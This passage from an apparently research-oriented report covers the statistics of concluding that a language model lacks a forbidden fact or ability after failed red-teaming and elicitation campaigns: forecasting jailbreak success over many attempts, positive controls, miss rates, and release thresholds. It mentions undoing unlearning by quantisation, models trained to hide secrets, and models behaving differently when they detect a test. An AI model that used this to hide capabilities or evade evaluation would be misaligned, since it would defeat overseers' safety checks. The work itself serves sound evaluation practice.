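| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, explains why we should expect a straight line. It predicts that the largest values from many distributions follow one of a few standard patterns, and this line corresponds to one of them.

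In misuse tests on Claude models, 72% of the new method's forecasts for the best prompt, across all test sizes, were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

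The forecasts were much more accurate when the researchers measured each prompt's success rate by repeated sampling and accepted any answer that contained a key term. In those tests, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This method works without access to output probabilities, but it takes far more compute.

Many weak prompts can add up to a large risk. If prompts have success probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds in a single attempt each is

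1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

With 100,000 prompts that each work once in 50,000 attempts, this is 86%, although no single prompt is any use on its own.

The method relies on only ten data points, so a few unusual prompts can change the forecast. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and always drew the prompts from the same source. People who adapt their prompts to the model's answers could do better than any such forecast predicts.

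### Predicting success over many attempts

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extrapolate from counts of successes, so their method also works when evaluators see only the model's answers. They make n attempts at each of many harmful requests and count the successes for each. They then use the beta-binomial model to find the beta distribution of success rates that makes those counts most probable. This is better than fitting the distribution directly to the observed rates, because a request that fails 100 times may still have a success rate above zero.

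The larger the distribution's parameter α, the faster the remaining requests give way. If a share S of the requests has succeeded at least once in n attempts, the predicted share after N attempts is

1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% within 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction. The baseline's error was 12.04 points.

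Early success rates can be misleading without such a prediction. In one of their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the method that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other method by the 15th. An evaluator who compared the two after one attempt at each request would have picked the weaker one for a long search.

Feng and colleagues stress that α describes a particular set of requests and can change if the set does. The prediction also assumes that success rates near zero follow the beta distribution, which is hard to check with 100 attempts. Any error from this assumption should matter less for a tenfold extrapolation than for the hundredfold one KnowSum uses to predict how many new items will appear.

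The method cannot estimate α for a single forbidden fact that has never appeared, so evaluators would have to take α from positive controls. If the model holds the fact, and the fact behaves like controls with an α of 0.3, then after 1,000 failures there is about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 9,000 attempts. With an α of 0.1, the chance is 21%.

### Whether artificial controls are too easy

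All this depends on controls that resemble the forbidden fact. Knowledge that someone has planted or suppressed may be easier to recover than knowledge that is hidden for other reasons. If so, the controls would overstate the detection rate, and a failed search would look like stronger evidence of absence than it is. Suppose the prior probability that the model holds the forbidden fact is 20%, and a search finds 90% of the controls. If the search fails to find the fact, that probability drops to 2.4%, assuming the search detects such facts as often as it detects controls. If it would detect them only half the time, the correct figure is 11%.

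Researchers who build these controls share the concern. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that its models differ from elicitation failures that might occur naturally. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from such models than from ones that hide them for reasons of their own. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise more naturally could be spread more widely through a model, making them harder to find.

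Cywiński and colleagues also ran into the problem in an earlier draft of their own work, where they trained the secret-word and gender models only on material related to the secrets. This biased the models' internal activity toward the secrets, which made methods that read that activity unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. To avoid this, they later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. An evaluator who had used the earlier models as controls would have trusted those methods too much.

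Some recovery methods work only because of how the knowledge was hidden. Unlearning often changes a model's weights very slightly, and storing the weights at lower precision can round those changes away, restoring something close to the original model. This can recover most of the suppressed facts, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a fact that a model learned poorly from one document.

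The most important difference seems to be how well the model learned the fact. Cywiński and colleagues taught each secret word with 300 conversations, and TOFU has 20 questions about each invented author. A model would learn a fact much less well if it slipped through a filter only once or twice.

Artificial controls can also be too hard. Nearly every method failed on the secret-word models because their training included attempts to extract the word. By contrast, nobody trains a model to conceal a fact that leaked through a filter.

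Facts that nobody planted or suppressed offer a comparison. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, the most likely answer was correct for 21% of questions, and at least one of 1,000 samples was correct for 44%. Sampling therefore added 23 percentage points, and the classifier identified correct answers that sampling never produced for another 9% of questions. By this rough measure, 1,000 samples recovered 23 of every 32 facts that the most likely answer missed, or 72%. The true figure is lower if some of the correct samples were lucky guesses, which Gekhman and colleagues consider possible. Even so, 72% is about twice the median recovery rate for repeated sampling on the unlearned models, so the artificial controls were not clearly easier than these natural facts. However, the studies used different models and questions, and the gap between internal and expressed knowledge also varied, from 14%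 for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Researchers have begun to look for more natural controls. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that censor certain subjects, which their developers did not build as test cases. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) identifies facts that a model holds but fails to recall. Its test supplies the first token of the answer (a word or part of one) and checks whether the model can complete it. To ensure the model isn't just following the hint, the test also supplies the beginnings of wrong answers of the same type that the model considers equally likely.

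Natural controls have a selection problem of their own. Evaluators can use a fact as a control only if they can show that the model holds it, usually by finding it with some method. Facts that no current method can find never become controls, so the measured detection rate is too high. Ecologists get the same bias when they use only sites where they have seen the species.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the controls before they search. They could add invented facts to the training data, each in only one or two documents, and count every fact that the search later misses as a failure. The search will miss some facts because the model never learned them, so the measured success rate will be too low instead of too high, which is the safer error when claiming that knowledge is absent.

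## What 1,000 failed attempts justify

Suppose the evaluators made their 1,000 attempts using ten methods, wrote ten prompts for each method, and sampled ten responses to each prompt. The methods might include direct questions, documents to continue, questions in other languages, and further training on unrelated text. None of the attempts produced the forbidden fact.

The 1,000 attempts were not independent draws, so they do not justify the 0.3% upper limit on the success rate that 1,000 independent failures would give. Counting prompts gives 100 failures and an upper limit of 3% on the share of similar prompts that would work within ten samples. Counting methods gives ten failures and an upper limit of 26% on the share of similar methods that would work.

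None of these limits is the probability that the model holds the fact. If one method could elicit it 1% of the time and the other nine never could, there would still be a 37% chance that all 1,000 attempts would fail.

### Treating the campaign as one trial

The evaluators can treat all 1,000 attempts as a single trial that either finds the fact or doesn't. They need only the trial's *miss rate*, the chance that it finds nothing when the model holds the fact. To measure this, they run the same methods, prompts and samples on positive controls. If the trial misses 10 of 50 controls, they estimate a miss rate of 20%. That estimate already includes the effect of any correlation between attempts, so they don't have to work out how the attempts depend on one another.

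With a 20% miss rate, a failed campaign multiplies the odds of presence by 0.2. If presence and absence were equally likely beforehand, the probability of presence falls to 17%. The miss rate was estimated from fifty controls and could be as high as about 32%, which would put the probability of presence at 24%.

Conservation managers make the same calculation when they try to remove an invasive species, as Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023) explain in *Invasive species eradication*. They estimate the chance that all their traps, cameras and searches together would detect a survivor if any remained in the area. They generally calculate this for the hardest case, in which survivors occupy only one small cell of the map. Evaluators can do the equivalent by using controls that the model learned as weakly as it might have learned a leaked fact.

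If a is the probability of absence before the search and t is the target, the search needs a detection rate of

(t − a) / (t × (1 − a))

Managers who are 90% sure that they have removed a species need a detection rate of 53% to become 95% sure, and 91% to become 99% sure. Evaluators who start from even odds need a detection rate of 99.0% to become 99% sure.

The prior matters here too. Ramsey and colleagues compare two islands where managers put out poison and equally thorough searches then found no rats. Managers should be more confident that the rats are gone from the island that the bait covered completely than from the one where it left large gaps. Similarly, a failed campaign supports a stronger conclusion of absence for a model whose developers filtered its training data carefully.

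### Adding a second campaign

Suppose a second team runs a campaign, also with a 20% miss rate, and finds nothing. If the two campaigns' misses are independent, 4% of the facts a model holds would be missed by both, and the probability that the model holds the fact falls from 17% to 4%. But if the second campaign misses 60% of what the first missed, 12% would be missed by both, and the probability falls only to 11%.

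| Prior probability of presence | After one failed campaign | After two, independent misses | After two, second misses 60% of what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 17% | 4% | 11% |
| 90% | 64% | 26% | 52% |

With a prior of 90%, two failed campaigns with overlapping misses still leave the fact more likely present than absent.

Doctors have the same problem when they retest patients. In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) consider a rapid COVID-19 test that detects 70% of infections and a laboratory test that detects 90%. If the misses are independent, giving the laboratory test to everyone with a negative rapid test raises the detection rate to 97%. If the tests tend to miss the same infections, the laboratory test detects less than 90% of those the rapid test missed. At worst, the rapid test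 misses every infection the laboratory test misses, and the combination detects 90%, no more than the laboratory test alone.

As with repeated wildlife surveys, retesting produces more false positives. The two tests together wrongly identify about 5% of uninfected people as infected, compared with 2% for the laboratory test alone.

Evaluators can measure the overlap by running both campaigns on the same controls. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes a similar check for repeated medical tests, with a separate gold-standard test to establish who has the disease. The estimate will be rough, because only the controls that the first campaign missed are informative. If the first campaign missed ten controls and the second misses six of them, the 95% upper limit on the overlap is 85%. At that limit, the probability of presence after both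 failures is 14.5%, only slightly lower than after the first failure alone.

Testing each method separately and multiplying the miss rates is also risky. Suppose ten methods each recover every control in a different set of 20. The upper limit on each miss rate is 14%, and multiplying the ten limits gives about 3 in a billion. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes an earlier result for systems that fail only when every component fails. If the failures can depend on one another in any way, testing the components separately gives no better limit than testing the whole system. The evaluators could claim only that the combined miss rate is below 1.5%, the same limit they would get if the whole campaign recovered all of 200 controls.

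### How many controls are enough

Even if a campaign recovers every control, its true miss rate may not be zero, because the rule of three also applies to the controls. With 20 out of 20 recovered, the miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports this limit for an evaluation that wrongly accepted none of 20 components, and compares it with a 20% tolerance set in advance. A finer count of the same results gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that count as only descriptive. Evaluators should similarly count 20 facts as 20 controls, even if they ask several questions about each.

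At a miss rate of 13.9% and even prior odds, a failed campaign gives an 88% probability of absence. Reaching 99% requires an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate, which means running 296 controls and recovering all of them.

| Prior probability of presence | Probability of absence after recovering 20 of 20 controls | Controls needed for 95% | Controls needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | 5 | 32 |
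| 50% | 88% | 56 | 296 |
| 90% | 44% | 511 | 2,668 |

These figures use the upper limit on the miss rate, which is deliberately pessimistic. Ramsey and colleagues instead describe calculating the final probability from the whole range of plausible detection rates. If the evaluators start with a uniform prior on the miss rate, its average after n recovered controls is 1/(n + 2). Starting from even odds, 20 controls then give a 96% probability of absence, and 97 controls give 99%. The average is better for making a decision, but the upper limit is better for supporting a claim that should hold even if the evaluators were unusually lucky in recovering the controls.

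Finding 296 suitable controls may be easier than recovering them all. A campaign with a 1% miss rate would recover all of them only about 5% of the time. For an 80% chance, it could miss no more than about 1 in 1,300. Current methods seem far from that miss rate. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tests several methods on 90 questions that censored models often answer falsely, and none eliminated the false answers. The best methods were continuing plain text outside the usual chat format, giving examples of truthful answers, and further training on general honesty.

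Even perfect controls can't establish every assumption. The evaluators might be 95% sure of each of four independent assumptions:

- The controls resemble the forbidden fact.
- The grader recognizes the fact in any wording.
- The model did not change during the search.
- The model did not treat the forbidden subject differently because it detected a test.

The probability that all four assumptions are true is then 81%. If a false assumption would make the campaign fail whether or not the model contains the fact, a 50% starting probability that the fact is present falls only to about 16%, even with 300 recovered controls.

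Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had similar difficulty with an "inability" argument, which is an argument that an AI system cannot cause some harm. They examined a small part of one, with seven components that all had to be true, and needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in that part. They caution that this applies to independent components, and that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

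### How much evidence a clean result contains

Kaur generalizes the calculation to tests for harmful behavior, where even an acceptable model may sometimes fail, just as a model without a fact may sometimes guess it. If one trial elicits harm with probability q₁ when risk is high and q₀ when it is acceptable, n independent trials without harm multiply the odds of high risk by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

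The strength of the evidence therefore depends on both the number of trials and the gap between the two rates. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates for a fixed set of prompts and for campaigns where testers adapt to the model's answers.

| Procedure | Independent trials | Success rate if risk is high | Success rate if risk is acceptable | Clean result multiplies the odds of high risk by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
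| Fixed prompts | 520 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 |
| Adaptive campaign | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive campaign | 5 | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |

One campaign that usually succeeds against risky models and rarely against acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 of the fixed prompts. Five campaigns that succeed almost equally often against both together provide slightly less. If the two success rates were identical, a clean result would provide no evidence. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate, which developers often publish alone, the wrong measure of a test's value.

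Kaur also insists on counting campaigns rather than prompts. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

However, starting again doesn't guarantee independent misses. Under the formula, which assumes independence, five failed campaigns with rates of 90% and 10% would multiply the odds of high risk by 1/59,049. But with an undetectable share of 5%, the multiplier could not fall below 1/20.

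For a forbidden fact that nobody could guess, q₀ is practically zero and q₁ is the share of controls that the campaign recovers. A campaign that recovers 80% of the controls but not the fact then multiplies the odds that the fact is present by 0.2, as before.

### False certification

Kaur calls it *false certification* when a model with a given harm rate passes a test without producing any harm. The table gives the probability of this, assuming the prompts are independent.

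| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The first size matches AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second matches the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed. To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, a test needs 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, but none has 2,995. Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate for common harms but much too small for rare ones.

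The probability that a model that passed is harmful still depends on the prior. Suppose a model is equally likely beforehand to have the 0.1% harm rate or to never produce harm. If the chance of false certification is 59%, a model that passes has a 37% probability of having the 0.1% harm rate.

Kaur claims that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. The two hypotheses are harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, which predict about 5.2 and 2.6 harmful answers. A single harm is fewer than either predicts, so it also favors the safer hypothesis. The example therefore compares two pieces of evidence for safety, and doesn't show that a clean result can outweigh evidence of danger.

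### Whether failure is evidence of incapability

Kaur makes a stronger claim about whether a model could produce some harmful output under *any* procedure. According to Kaur, a failed search has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on this question, however many attempts it includes, because a capable model would produce the output so rarely that the search would be almost as likely to fail as it would with an incapable one.

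This is true only when there are few attempts compared with the average number needed for one success. If each independent attempt succeeds once in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.59 after 520 failures but about 0.00005 after 10,000. The claim also conflicts with Kaur's own account of adaptive campaigns, where one failure can multiply the odds by 0.11.

The phrase "any procedure" does make the question harder, because it includes methods that nobody has tried or invented. If only such methods would work on a quarter of capable models, the undetectable share is 25%. A campaign that misses 20% of the rest then misses 40% overall:

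0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40

A failed campaign still lowers a 50% probability of capability to 29%. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1 only if the campaign couldn't detect almost any of the capable models. That may be true of a weak test, but evaluators shouldn't assume it of a campaign that recovers most of its controls. They still have to estimate the share of undetectable models by judgment, because it can't be measured with controls.

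A success is still stronger evidence than a failure. If a campaign recovers 80% of controls and has a 1% chance of a false success, a success multiplies the odds of capability by 80, while a failure divides them by about 5.

### Setting a threshold

Whether a 17% probability of presence is low enough depends on the costs of each mistake. Kaur defines L as the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Release is then the better choice only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1/L. The failed search must therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most

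1 / (L × prior odds)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the prior odds are even, releasing requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. This means the clean results must be at most a hundredth as likely under the higher harm rate as under the lower one. When the lower rate is half the higher, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

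With even prior odds, the evaluators can justify release after one failed campaign only if a leak would be at most five times as bad as a delay. After two failed campaigns, that limit rises to 25 times if their misses are independent, but only to about 8 times if the second misses 60% of what the first missed. If the prior is 10% instead of 50%, a single failed campaign justifies release even if a leak would be 45 times as bad as a delay.

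A confidence threshold that is strict enough for one fact can be too lenient for a list of facts. Ramsey and colleagues describe ten areas, with managers 95% sure that they have removed a pest from each one. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten areas are free of the pest is only 60%. The same calculation applies to an evaluator who is 95% sure that each of ten forbidden facts is absent.

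Managers often ignore such calculations and declare success after a customary period without a sighting, such as two years for animals or three to five for weeds. Ramsey and colleagues discuss two better rules. The first is to stop once the probability of absence passes a fixed threshold, which is easy to explain but arbitrary. The second is to stop when the cost of searching plus the expected cost of a wrong declaration is lowest, although losses such as damage to biodiversity are hard to price.

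Under the second rule, another campaign can be worth running even if it would probably miss a fact that the first one missed. Suppose that releasing a model with the fact costs $10 million, a campaign costs $200,000, and the developers can cheaply remove any fact they find. After one failure, the probability that the fact is present is 17%. An independent second campaign would prevent an average loss of $1.3 million. A campaign that misses the fact in 60% of the cases where the first one missed it would prevent an average loss of about $670,000, which is still more than the campaign costs.

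If the second campaign also fails, an independent third one is still worth about $310,000. But if the misses overlap, so that a third campaign would miss 90% of what the first two missed, it would prevent an average loss of about $110,000, which is less than its cost. The evaluators should then stop running such campaigns, even though the probability of presence is 11%, compared with 4% if the campaigns were independent. The remaining risk may be too high for release, in which case they need a different kind of evidence.

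### What a report should include

Readers can't calculate any of this from a statement that no attempt succeeded. Kaur points out that laboratories routinely build models known to have an ability but almost never report how often their tests detect it. In nine public documents about leading models, only one result included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 lists four harmful results from 328 prompts, but the company sampled five answers per prompt. As Kaur explains, readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that were harmful.

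A useful report of failed elicitation would state:

- the exact fact or ability, the class of procedures, and what counted as success
- the numbers of methods, prompts and samples, and whether later attempts built on earlier ones
- the exact model version, sampling settings and active safeguards
- the number of controls, how the evaluators chose them, and how many the complete campaign recovered
- how often a model without the fact succeeds by luck
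- the prior probability with the reasons for it, and the resulting probability of presence
- the threshold for action, and whether the evaluators set it before the search

Existing guidance covers much of this list. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under this standard, developers should state which scores would "rule out" an ability, whether they chose those scores in advance, and what would show their conclusion to be false. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the less developed items in all three reports.

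NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, gives more practical advice. It recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried and discarded, and never report final results on the questions they used to improve their prompts. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and holding back the rest for the final test. Interpreting the results is outside its scope.

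The same separation matters for controls, because a campaign tuned on them will recover them more often than it would recover a new fact. If evaluators held back 20–30% of 300 controls, only 60 to 90 would count toward the miss rate. If the campaign recovered all of those, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 3–5%, compared with 1% if all 300 counted. NAAIMES notes that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, so evaluators with many controls can hold back a larger share.

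### Where further effort helps most

Drawing more samples is the easiest way to extend a search, but how much it helps depends on how many facts are almost impossible to elicit. If misses on the controls follow the beta-distribution formula that Feng and colleagues used, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the miss rate by 10^(−α). The table compares this with other ways to extend a failed campaign that had a 20% miss rate and even prior odds. Each row assumes that the extra search also finds nothing.

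| Additional work | Probability of presence |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 9,000 more attempts of the same kinds, α = 0.1 | 14% |
| 9,000 more attempts of the same kinds, α = 0.3 | 9% |
| Second campaign that misses 60% of the first's misses | 11% |
| Second campaign with independent misses | 4% |
| Search of the training data that would find the fact eight times in nine | 2% |

The table leaves out adding controls because controls measure the miss rate without reducing it. They are still the first priority for evaluators who have none, who can't tell whether their campaign misses 20% of held facts or 90%. Once evaluators have a few dozen controls, it is probably better to study the ones the campaign missed and develop a method that recovers them. More samples are worthwhile only if the controls show that further sampling still turns up new facts.

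The data search in the last row of the table requires access to the training data, which outside evaluators often lack. Its result looks favorable partly because the calculation assumes that the search and the campaign miss facts independently. They may not, because a single passing mention in unusual wording could escape the search and also leave the model with only a weak memory of the fact. The search should therefore look for paraphrases and translations as well as exact matches, and evaluators can measure its miss rate by planting such passages in the data before they search.
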